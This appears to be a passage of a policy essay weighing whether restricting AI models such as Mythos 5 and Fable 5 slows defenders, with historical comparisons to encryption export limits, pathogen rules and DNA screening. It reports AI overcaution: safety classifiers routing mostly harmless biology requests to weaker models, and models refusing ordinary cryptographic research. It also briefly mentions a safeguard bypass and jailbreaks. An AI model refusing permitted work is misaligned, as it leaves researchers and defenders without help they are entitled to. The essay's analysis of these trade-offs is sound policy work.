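The need to prepare is the best of these reasons, because an agency with unrepaired systems is also a defender and may need a longer adaptation buffer. But the order also took the models from people who could have helped repair those systems. The other reasons don't justify an order of this scope either. The worry about China was a reason for closer checks on who received Mythos 5, and Anthropic had already cut off the company in question. The bypass affected Fable 5, so it was a poor reason to take Mythos 5 from vetted American organisations.

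An official with a few hours to decide might still reasonably stop everything first and investigate afterwards, but that would justify a halt of several days more easily than one of two and a half weeks. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, also questioned the order's legal basis, telling Fortune that it relied on powers never designed for publicly available AI systems.

### What attackers could use instead

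The critics' main evidence for the third premise is the test in which Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, matters most here because it is open-weight.

Anthropic had strong reasons to say this, because the order had taken its best products off the market soon after the company filed to sell shares to the public. In its account, Anthropic didn't say how many attempts the other models needed or how much guidance they had, and a flaw is easier to find when the tester already knows where it is. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security, assessed Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request and also thought the government had overreacted. The open letter's signatories said that other models could do the same. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company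 ThreatLocker, offered somewhat more independent support. He told Fortune that in a demonstration that week he had used a weaker Claude model to take over a machine completely with ransomware.

Attackers therefore probably lost little of the capability that Amazon reported, but they may not have had a substitute for everything the two models could do. Stamos said that Fable 5 could write a proof of concept, a short program showing that a flaw is real, which helps defenders understand the flaw and gives attackers a starting point. He said that only the Mythos models could turn such programs into fully autonomous attacks.

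Some people who disliked the order also disliked the letter. SC Media reports that Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, thought the letter's statements contradicted each other, and that Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran, accused signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat. The letter's argument does have a tension in it, as does Cisco Talos's argument about the safety penalty, because if Kimi is a good substitute for attackers, it is also one for defenders.

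The critics could resolve the tension by treating the two models separately. Fable 5's safeguards already kept most of its hacking ability from attackers, so withdrawing it took little from them, while defenders also lost its help with ordinary programming. Attackers could have got Mythos 5 only through one of the trusted partners, so withdrawing it hurt approved defenders and protected the public only against leaks. Korman pointed out, though, that most defenders had no access to Mythos 5.

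Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, defends the third premise differently. He argues that attackers were winning long before AI. At companies where he worked, testers hired to break in succeeded alarmingly often. If a shortage of newly discovered flaws had been holding attackers back, AI should have caused a surge in break-ins, and he saw none. So he thinks a better model gives attackers little they need. Defenders know of far more problems than they have the staff to fix, and he hopes each security engineer will eventually have a hundred AI agents to help.

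The strongest models had gone only to vetted organisations, so the lack of a surge shows little about what would happen if criminals got them. And if attackers don't need new flaws, finding more of them won't help defenders much either. Saxe answers that agents will also spot badly configured systems and help to repair them. He admits that this will take an enormous amount of innovation, and he wants students, hobbyists and junior engineers to have access because he expects much of that innovation to come from them. If he is right, the main harm of the June order was to delay tools that nobody had built yet, and that harm is hard to measure.

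Saxe blames the order on the people who discuss AI policy. He says they include national security analysts, safety staff at AI companies and famous machine-learning researchers, but too few people who have defended a network. He says he would still support locking down a frontier model if the evidence ever supported it.

### Was the harm to defenders measured?

The letter and its supporters predicted harm, but in the coverage by Axios, Fortune and SC Media, none of them points to a specific break-in or delayed patch that resulted from the withdrawal. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that the suspension "weakens defenses" and assumed that adversaries already had frontier models or something nearly as good. He may be right, but his claim rests on that assumption rather than on recorded losses.

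The direct harm seems to have been small. Few defenders could have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been public for only three days. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available. In the timing model, the order delayed defenders' access by at most about 0.6 months, and by less for the infrastructure organisations that got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing how many flaws the trusted partners reported before, during and after the withdrawal, but the period is so short that they might not find one.

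Even so, the timing was awkward. During the withdrawal, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems were months away. They urged organisations to start "using AI deliberately to strengthen defense", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

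Critics worried more about lasting effects. Stamos said the government had set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research. After the government lifted the controls, Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that every American developer was now under pressure to add oversensitive safeguards so that officials would not single it out. Anthropic's stricter classifier is one example. She had called the order an own goal and called the safeguards that followed friendly fire. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so she expects those that most need help to end up with the weaker model that answers when Fable 5's classifier blocks a request.

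Moussouris concedes that some safeguards can stay. She also concedes that losing the two models inconvenienced Chinese developers, who had been training their own models partly on the output of American ones, but says they carried on with GPT-5.5 and others. Her company sells help managing software flaws, and she advises the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. She also draws on experience of the two earlier controls, which have a much longer record.

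### Weak ciphers in the 1990s

For much of the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, so software companies could generally export only products with short encryption keys, usually limited to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one such key by trial and error in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. A 128-bit key, which Americans could use inside the United States, has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values.

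Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore produced a version with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everybody else. Websites needed to communicate with both, so the protocol that protects web traffic included "export" options with deliberately weak keys. At the start of each connection, the browser listed the options it could use and the server picked one. The US government relaxed the export rules in 2000, and browsers eventually stopped asking for the weak options. But many servers still accepted them, because removing old code takes work and might cut off users with old browsers.

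In March 2015 a team that included researchers from the French institute INRIA and Microsoft announced an attack called FREAK, which took advantage of this leftover code:

1. The attacker sits between a browser and a website, for instance on a public wireless network, and changes the browser's opening message so that it asks for an export key.
2. The server sends a 512-bit key of the kind that the old rules allowed.
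3. The browser never asked for this key, but accepts it because of a programming error.
4. The attacker works out the matching secret key, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, and can then read or alter the traffic.

Many servers used the same export key until they restarted, so an attacker could do the calculation once and reuse the result. When the team announced the attack, more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export keys. The browsers with the error included Apple's Safari and the built-in browser on many Android phones.

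Two months later came Logjam, which Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). It exploited the export version of Diffie–Hellman, another method of agreeing on keys. This time the weakness was in the protocol, so a browser could be vulnerable without any programming error. Most vulnerable servers used the same large prime number. After a week of preparatory computing with that prime, an attacker could break each connection in about a minute. Around 7 per cent of the million most popular websites were exposed to this attack.

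So a rule that the government had largely abandoned in 2000 was still weakening defences 15 years later, in America as well as abroad. Moussouris goes further, saying the controls led to "a wildfire of global exploitation". FREAK and Logjam alone don't support that claim. Researchers found and demonstrated both, and at the time there was no public evidence that criminals had used either. The programmers who left the weak options in place share the blame.

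The controls did little to keep strong encryption from determined adversaries. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The controls probably did slow the spread of strong encryption among ordinary users abroad, which suited the agencies that wanted to read those users' messages.

Saxe, Moussouris and Baloo all cite the 1990s limits on encryption as a warning about AI. The comparison is imperfect because encryption is itself a countermeasure, so limiting it was bound to hurt people who needed protection. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers more directly, so limiting it may protect some people. The more useful lesson is that a security weakness introduced to satisfy a government can outlast the government's demand. Anthropic's safety margin also outlasted the June order, but Anthropic can change a classifier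 on its own servers in a day, whereas no single company could remove the export ciphers from everyone's servers.

### The Wassenaar rules on intrusion software

About 40 countries coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2013 they added controls on intrusion software, mainly because companies were selling spying tools to governments that used them against journalists and dissidents. They defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that also takes data, changes data or makes a program run an outsider's instructions.

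The drafters knew that this definition covered many things researchers write, so instead of intrusion software itself they controlled the products used to create, deliver and operate it, and the "technology" for developing it. In export law, technology includes technical information. To convince a software company that a flaw is serious, a researcher often has to explain how to get past the software's protections and run their own code. Someone developing intrusion software needs the same explanation, so sending it to a company in another country could require a licence.

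The exemption for published information put responsible disclosure at a disadvantage, because someone might need a licence to warn a software maker in confidence before announcing a flaw, but not to announce it publicly straight away. Responders in different countries might also need a licence to compare samples from an ongoing attack, and waiting weeks for one would defeat the purpose.

In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed to apply the rules in the United States and require licences for exports to every country except Canada. It received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Officials agreed to rewrite the proposal, then asked the other Wassenaar members to change the text of the controls. Moussouris joined the American delegation as a technical expert. The first attempt, in 2016, achieved little,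 but in December 2017 the members exempted information shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. They also narrowed the wording on products to cover tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software, rather than anything that communicates with it.

American defenders escaped most of the harm because the government never enforced the original wording on them. In other countries, which had already adopted it, the wording had some effect, though apparently a modest one. In 2015, for example, Hewlett-Packard pulled out of sponsoring a Tokyo hacking contest that awards researchers prizes for revealing flaws, because complying was difficult.

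The case also includes an exception to the third premise. Export controls can hinder the misuse of a technology when its suppliers run legitimate businesses. Criminals ignored the rules, as critics expected, but the companies selling spying tools couldn't, because they operated openly and needed their governments' permission to export. In 2016, Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, one of the best known of these companies.

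### What made the controls costly

| | Encryption limits | Wassenaar rules of 2013 | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Most strong encryption sold abroad | Information about exploits as well as spying tools | Two whole models, and in practice every user |
| Notice | Years | Years in the United States | Hours |
| Exemption for defenders | A few, mainly for banks | None for private disclosure until 2017 | None until 26 June |
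| Substitutes for attackers | Foreign products | Many for criminals, fewer for spyware companies' customers | Other models, at least for the flaws in Amazon's findings |

In the timing model, a control delays defenders more if it is broad, sudden or has no exemption. Substitutes reduce the delay to attackers, and they matter most because a control that attackers can easily avoid has little benefit to weigh against even minor harm to defenders. A broad and sudden control might still be worthwhile if attackers had no substitutes.

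The lack of an exemption is usually the easiest fault to correct. In the 2017 text, negotiators described legitimate disclosure well enough to exempt it, and in the approval of 26 June, officials named the organisations that should keep Mythos 5. Advance notice lets affected people point out such faults before they do damage. American security companies had time to do this in 2015, but Stamos and the other signatories could object only after the models were gone.

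### Cryptography research in December 2026

By late 2026 the argument had moved from tools to mathematical knowledge. Much internet encryption depends on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for any attacker to solve. Governments and companies had already begun replacing it with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different problems and should withstand future quantum computers. Cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in encryption, helps attackers break a system and defenders decide whether to trust it.

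VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies had not broken widely used encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it, and it was unclear whether all of them paused.

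The New York Times had reported the request on 3 December. In its account, as summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further research to a small team working closely with the agency. OpenAI had apparently already acted on its own in mid-November, when its chief research officer reportedly told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions could break cryptography. The NSA has since disputed reports that it had requested a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

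The NSA's public statement was less controversial. On 2 December it called for an immediate speed-up of the move to post-quantum cryptography, and eight large technology companies backed the call. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) portrays the week's warnings as a muddle that left even security experts unsure how serious the danger was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply.

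In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. Both companies planned to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, having originally expected the move to take several years. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They announced no pause, and argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

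The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports caution about disclosing discoveries, because defenders may need time to work out what a discovery means and protect their systems. She opposes slowing the research itself for two reasons. People can trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her view is common among cryptographers.

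Her second reason depends on how soon others could make the same discoveries. If the work needs unreleased models and a lot of computing power, most attackers may be well behind, and stealing the findings from an American company could be their quickest way to get them. A pause would leave less to steal, while the careful disclosure Goldwasser prefers doesn't address the risk of theft unless the companies can also keep their unpublished findings secure.

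Her first reason is strongest for cryptography that people intend to keep using. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method of signing digital documents. The attack affected no production system, so designers could respond before anybody depended on HAWK. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, because the world was still choosing its new algorithms.

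The case for continuing research into attacks is weaker for older systems that everyone has been told to replace. Defenders already have the replacements and can install them without knowing a better attack on the old systems. Much of the benefit of this research has already come from showing that the change is urgent. More research might show which systems to replace first, but it would also create more knowledge for attackers to steal. A pause limited to these systems could therefore delay attackers without delaying defenders much, which the June order did not do.

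A wider restriction would again be too broad. Abdullahi (2026), in *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research*, relays a Reuters report that the agency was considering limits on this research. Companies and independent experts replied that such controls would damage national security, according to Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that consumers, businesses and the government may be more exposed if researchers can't look for weaknesses.

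Some academics say they have already lost access to AI help with their research. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but reports that frontier models have begun refusing colleagues' ordinary cryptographic research, including work the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. He fears that the NSA could stifle independent research, as he says it has tried to do at various times over the past half-century. The evidence for these refusals is anecdotal so far. If they are widespread, they hinder the people best placed to check the new standards independently of the agency and the companies. The companies say that those standards use different mathematics from the systems with the newly found weaknesses, so safeguards could in principle treat research on the two differently.

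## Restrictions on biology and the making of medical countermeasures

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine usually takes years to design, test in animals and then in volunteers, manufacture and administer. The work may also require growing the pathogen the vaccine is meant to protect against, so a vaccine developer's questions can look much like an attacker's.

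### Where the time goes in making a vaccine

Testing and manufacture took up nearly all of the time needed to develop Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the American company settled on its vaccine design two days later, so a better AI model for the design step could have saved at most two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine in mid-December, eleven months after the sequence was published, which was still extraordinarily fast for a vaccine.

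But the design was quick only because scientists had spent years studying related viruses and learning how to stabilise the protein that the vaccine imitates. AI may greatly speed up such research, and restrictions on AI may slow it. The harm to defenders would then come mostly in the years before an outbreak, when it is hardest to notice.

AI developers themselves expect other delays to matter more. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that many aspects of speeding up drug development depend more on policy and operational bottlenecks than on scientific capability. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* reported that no drug discovered or designed entirely by AI had passed phase 3 trials, the large human trials that normally come before approval. Money can be a bottleneck too. A Canadian government laboratory had an Ebola vaccine that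 protected monkeys by 2005, but it reached large human trials only after the West African epidemic of 2014 made it urgent.

In the timing model, these factors greatly lengthen D, the time defenders need to deploy a countermeasure. If attackers and defenders get a capability in the same month and a vaccine takes a year, the exposure window is twelve months. A restriction that delays attackers by four months shortens it to eight, whereas the same delay would close the three-month window in the software example. A short delay is therefore less likely to be enough in biology. Preventing the attack altogether is worth more, because a pathogen that spreads from person to person may need to be released only once.

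### Fable 5's biology safeguards

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its classifiers sent almost all biology requests to a weaker Claude model. Many AI researchers objected as soon as they learned of this, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

In August, Anthropic said it had restricted the model because its tests showed that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and could give a malicious person capabilities they could not find anywhere else. If so, this safeguard is much better justified than the one Anthropic added after Amazon's warning, which blocked help that other models also gave. Anthropic also says that the alternative to limiting biologists' access was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier, which would have made programmers and other users wait longer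 for Fable 5.

Good uses are also hard to tell from bad ones outside vaccine work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a common medicine for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a more precise classifier. The company had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in more detail, and had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on them. Anthropic then retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, about 85 per cent fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model.

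So Fable 5 now answered about 85 of every 100 biology requests it had been blocking. Unless Anthropic also became more tolerant of risk, most of the requests blocked in June and July must have been harmless. The announcement doesn't say how many of the other 15 were also harmless, or how many attackers, if any, the first classifier had stopped.

The people who gained most from the update were students, doctors, and patients trying to understand their symptoms or test results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5. People develop vaccines and antidotes in these fields, so the update did little for most makers of medical countermeasures. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The objection's second premise, that restrictions affect defenders, is at least as well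 supported in biology as in cybersecurity.

It is harder to say how much worse the defenders' work became. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page for a later version, contains some evidence. Like the original pair, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 differ only in their safeguards. On a general test of scientific work by AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. On a protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent, and the less powerful Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 per cent when Anthropic ran it without safeguards.

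Those are small differences, but they probably understate the loss to a vaccine laboratory. A general science test can include many tasks that no biology classifier would block, so its average score is a poor measure of virology performance. The Opus 5.5 score also comes from a version that ordinary customers can't use, and a biologist whose request Opus 5.5 refuses gets no benefit from its skill at protein design.

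### Who gets vetted access

Anthropic's remedy for professionals came on 27 August, eleven weeks after Fable 5's launch. *Expanding support for scientists* offered subscriptions to laboratories and up to $50,000 in credits per project, but kept researchers in biology and chemistry on Anthropic's Opus models for the time being. For these researchers, the delay to defenders' access (f in the timing model) was therefore at least two and a half months.

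The Life Sciences Verification Program has since opened, giving vetted life-science professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. As of Mythos 5.2, they can apply to use Anthropic's most capable model. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which a company with a confidential vaccine design may not want. Anthropic is working on a system that would monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

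OpenAI has two access schemes. The narrower one is for GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model launched in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says the model helps with tasks such as analysing genes and proteins, medicinal chemistry, planning experiments and working out why one failed. At first, only business customers in the United States could apply, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users in secure environments. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that eligible organisations worldwide could apply from 11 September. A vaccine institute in Brazil, for example, therefore had to wait almost five months longer to apply than an American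 competitor.

The other scheme covers OpenAI's general models, and its terms are in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Approved uses include developing vaccines, diagnostics and medical countermeasures, as well as public-health work and biosecurity. Applicants must prove their identity, and the research must fit their institution's mission. OpenAI also asks about channels for reporting misconduct, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect someone has misused their access.

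On paper, makers of countermeasures are among the main intended users of these schemes. A large drug company will already have most of the required controls, but a small university laboratory may not, and may have too few staff to set them up. Neither company offering access states on its pages how many applicants it has approved or how long approval takes, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much of the delay trusted access removes.

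An insider may have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, in which spores posted to American journalists and politicians infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines and who died before any trial. *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) notes that he had been a researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute for 30 years. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a defender who would have passed almost any check of his credentials. Vetting can make attackers much rarer among users, but even one may be enough to cause serious harm.

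### Research on dangerous pathogens after 2001

The anthrax letters also led to the best evidence on how much biological restrictions hinder defenders. American rules on dangerous pathogens were modest at first. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had links to white supremacists, used a false letterhead to obtain plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection. No law stopped him from having them, and he was eventually convicted of wire fraud. From 1997, laboratories had to register before sending or receiving select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a government list.

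After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI tried to find out which laboratories held the strain involved, but the register left out laboratories that had simply kept it in a freezer. Congress responded with the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002. Together, these laws barred certain people from possessing select agents, required laboratories to register any they held, and required everyone with access to pass a government security check.

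Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied the effects of these laws in the journal PNAS in 2010. They collected the published research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus and compared the periods before and after 2002, looking at how many papers appeared, who wrote them and which institutions worked together. For a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the laws did not cover. They then divided the number of papers by American research funding for each organism. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives these figures:

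| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The study's main finding from this is that research on select agents became two to five times as expensive. But papers on the control organism also became more expensive, which select agent laws cannot explain. Dividing by the control's increase leaves anthrax papers about 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers about 1.5 times as expensive. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reported that the control's figures stayed the same, but it gave no numbers for them. If they did stay the same, the whole increase would need explaining.

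Morse thinks the study can't show that the laws were responsible for the rest. He co-chaired the committee that devised the original rules, so he has a stake, but his reasons are good. The study did not account for the kind of research people were doing. Experiments on animals in high-security laboratories cost far more than experiments on bacteria in a dish, and the price of the animals was rising. Universities were also making scientists pay more of their salaries out of grants.

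The timing also makes the laws' effect hard to isolate, because funding for work on anthrax and Ebola rose sharply after the attacks, just as the laws came in. A sudden increase in funding tends to lower the number of papers per dollar for several years even without new rules, because institutions spend the money on buildings and equipment, and newcomers take time to get results. *Klebsiella* researchers had no such increase, so comparing the two groups doesn't remove its effect.

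Several harms that critics of the laws had predicted did not show up in the study. The total number of papers on both select agents rose. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that scientists did not leave the field en masse, and that no small group of institutions became its gatekeepers. New scientists entered the field, though many didn't stay. Collaboration with foreign researchers declined for anthrax but not for Ebola.

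Interviews make it more plausible that the rules caused at least some of the loss. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army institute, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that in 1998 a new colleague could get clearance for the most secure laboratory in about a month, but by 2010 it took six to nine months to get into even a less secure one for training. Her team had also spent nine months trying to obtain a sample of the virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. A German institute had the sample, and other countries had adopted strict laws of their own. Some of these delays came from rules the Army had added to the legal ones. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes similar extra programmes at other government agencies.

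Hensley nevertheless called the regulations "the price of doing business", and most of her colleagues seem to have accepted them too, though they disliked how the rules worked. Morse cites a survey in which 93.4 per cent of investigators said the government should regulate these agents. Respondents rated the security check on individuals as the most effective part. In an earlier survey, about 40 per cent said they had spent research money on compulsory security improvements.

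The benefits of these laws are uncertain. Laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released select agents between 2004 and 2010, and none turned out to involve theft. But there is no comparable record from before the laws, and thefts may have been very rare then too. Many select agents also occur in nature, so rules for laboratories can't fully prevent people from obtaining them.

Later work has added detail but no better numbers. Berger and colleagues interviewed people at universities, companies and public-health laboratories, and found that some institutions had stopped working on select agents because of the expense and paperwork. Even an exemption took time to document. They stressed that their cases were illustrative and that hardly any data existed on the indirect effects. Interviewees suggested remedies such as a dedicated compliance budget and moving the paperwork from scientists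 to a central office. The government had already made one sensible change after 2010 by reserving the strictest rules for the agents most likely to cause mass casualties or other devastating harm.

### The gain-of-function pause

A pause on research is less selective than a security check. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the controversial kind could make a virus deadlier or better at spreading. In October 2014, after several accidents at American government laboratories had come to light that summer, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could be expected to do this to influenza, SARS or MERS viruses. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

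The policy did not restrict most work on naturally occurring viruses. An agency could also exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) halted 21 projects, some of which were clearly meant to develop countermeasures. MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease that appeared in 2012, doesn't make ordinary mice ill, so Ralph Baric, a virologist at the University of North Carolina, and others were developing versions of the virus that did. This would let them test vaccines and drugs on mice before people. The wording of the pause covered making a virus more harmful to mice, because mice are mammals, even though the purpose was to protect humans.

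In December 2014, the NIH exempted the MERS mouse work. Over the three years of the pause, it exempted ten of the 21 projects, five on MERS and five on influenza. The other eleven stayed paused until December 2017, when the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review. The new system excluded disease surveillance and the making of vaccine strains from its definition of enhanced pathogens, which made the same kind of mistake less likely.

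In the MERS case, a restriction clearly stopped defensive work that nobody had meant to stop. The exemption also worked, since it let the project resume after about two months, which is a long time in incident response but a short time in vaccine development. The delay might have been longer if Baric had been less well known, or if the NIH had not funded and understood the work.

Scientists disagree about whether the remaining eleven projects would have produced countermeasures. Supporters of gain-of-function research on influenza, such as Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, argued that it shows which wild strains are most likely to cause a pandemic, so that governments can prepare vaccines against them. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, replied that safer kinds of research would do more for vaccines, and that an accident with an enhanced virus could itself start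 a pandemic. No one has identified a vaccine that the pause delayed, but such a delay would be very hard to detect, whereas defenders in software can point to the flaws they found and fixed.

### Leaving pathogen data out of AI models

Some developers of biological AI models restrict them earlier, by leaving certain data out of training. These models learn from genetic or protein sequences. Many are open-weight, so people can run them without going through a classifier on the developer's servers. Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute published in 2025, learned from the DNA of more than 100,000 species, but its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes protein models, removed viral and toxin data from the training data for its open model ESM3.

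The exclusion worked as intended, leaving Evo 2 poor at tasks involving human viruses. It did little better than chance at predicting how mutations affect their proteins. This is a real disadvantage for defenders, because vaccine makers want to know how a virus is likely to change so that they can prepare for new variants. But the weakness was confined to the subject Arc had left out. Evo 2 remained useful for studying human genes and the viruses that attack bacteria, which doctors may be able to use against resistant infections.

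General language models show a similar pattern. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from a model's training data. The model did about as well as before on unrelated subjects, and it didn't recover the missing knowledge even after 10,000 steps of retraining. It could still use such information when it was in the prompt. This is stronger protection than a refusal that a jailbreak can undo, but scientists with a legitimate need can't get round the gap either. A trusted access scheme can't restore what the model never learned, so the developer would have to train a second version for them.

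The protection from excluding data may be less durable for biological models. Black and colleagues (2025) retrained Evo 2 on data about viruses that infect humans and found that some of the missing ability came back. The recovery was slight, with a score of 0.6 on one prediction task where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Retraining takes data, computing power and skill. A vaccine institute is more likely than a lone criminal to have all three, which would make exclusion one of the few restrictions that hinder attackers more than defenders, though a state weapons programme would have them too.

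Scientists disagree about whether to go further. More than 100 of them called in early 2026 for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used to train AI, Axios reported. Such controls would address retraining better than leaving the data out of one model does, because they would also make the data harder to obtain. Other scientists think models are the wrong place to intervene. In 2024, over 170 protein designers signed a statement saying the benefits of current AI for protein design far outweighed its potential for harm. They promised to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. David Baker, the field's best-known figure, has argued for concentrating on DNA synthesis, the step where a digital design becomes a physical molecule.

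Few developers have adopted any restriction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Defenders and attackers who need a model trained on viral data can usually find one, so data exclusion at Arc has probably hindered neither side much.

### Countermeasures that restrictions barely touch

DNA-order screening is the countermeasure the two camps come closest to agreeing on. A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA usually orders it from a specialist supplier. Some suppliers compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer is a genuine researcher. A group of leading suppliers has done this voluntarily since 2009. They did not need a frontier model to start screening, and an attacker who gets dangerous advice from an unrestricted AI may still have to get past their checks.

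The main obstacle is incomplete coverage. The American select agent rules cover some synthetic DNA, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that they are too narrow and omit other sequences of concern. In this case, tighter regulation would strengthen a countermeasure by closing the gap. It would also inconvenience some legitimate customers, though much less than losing access to the DNA would.

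Screening depends partly on AI. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that freely available protein-design tools could disguise dangerous sequences well enough to get past some screening software. They told suppliers in confidence and helped them write an update, which caught about 97 per cent of the disguised sequences most likely to work. They published the study only afterwards and gave the sensitive details only to vetted researchers. The work closely resembled finding and patching a software flaw, and the defenders needed the same tools an attacker would use. A ban on those tools would have hindered the work unless it exempted the defenders.

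Protective equipment does not require AI. A good respirator filters out airborne particles whether the pathogen in them is natural or engineered, and a hospital can buy it before anyone knows which disease is coming. When COVID-19 arrived, the American government's stockpile held about 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. It had run low because nobody had replaced most of the masks that hospitals used in the 2009 influenza pandemic, not because of any restriction on research or software.

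Disease monitoring also consists mostly of collecting samples, for instance from sewage or arriving air passengers, and paying laboratories to test them. AI may help to identify an unfamiliar pathogen in the results. Rules on select agents can cause more trouble than rules on AI, because a public-health laboratory that identifies a select agent has to account for it. The information is valuable even when the methods are simple. If infections double every week, a city that detects an outbreak three weeks earlier has an eighth as many cases when it starts to respond. It can begin handing out masks while scientists work on a vaccine.

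## Whether slowing AI gives defenders time to prepare

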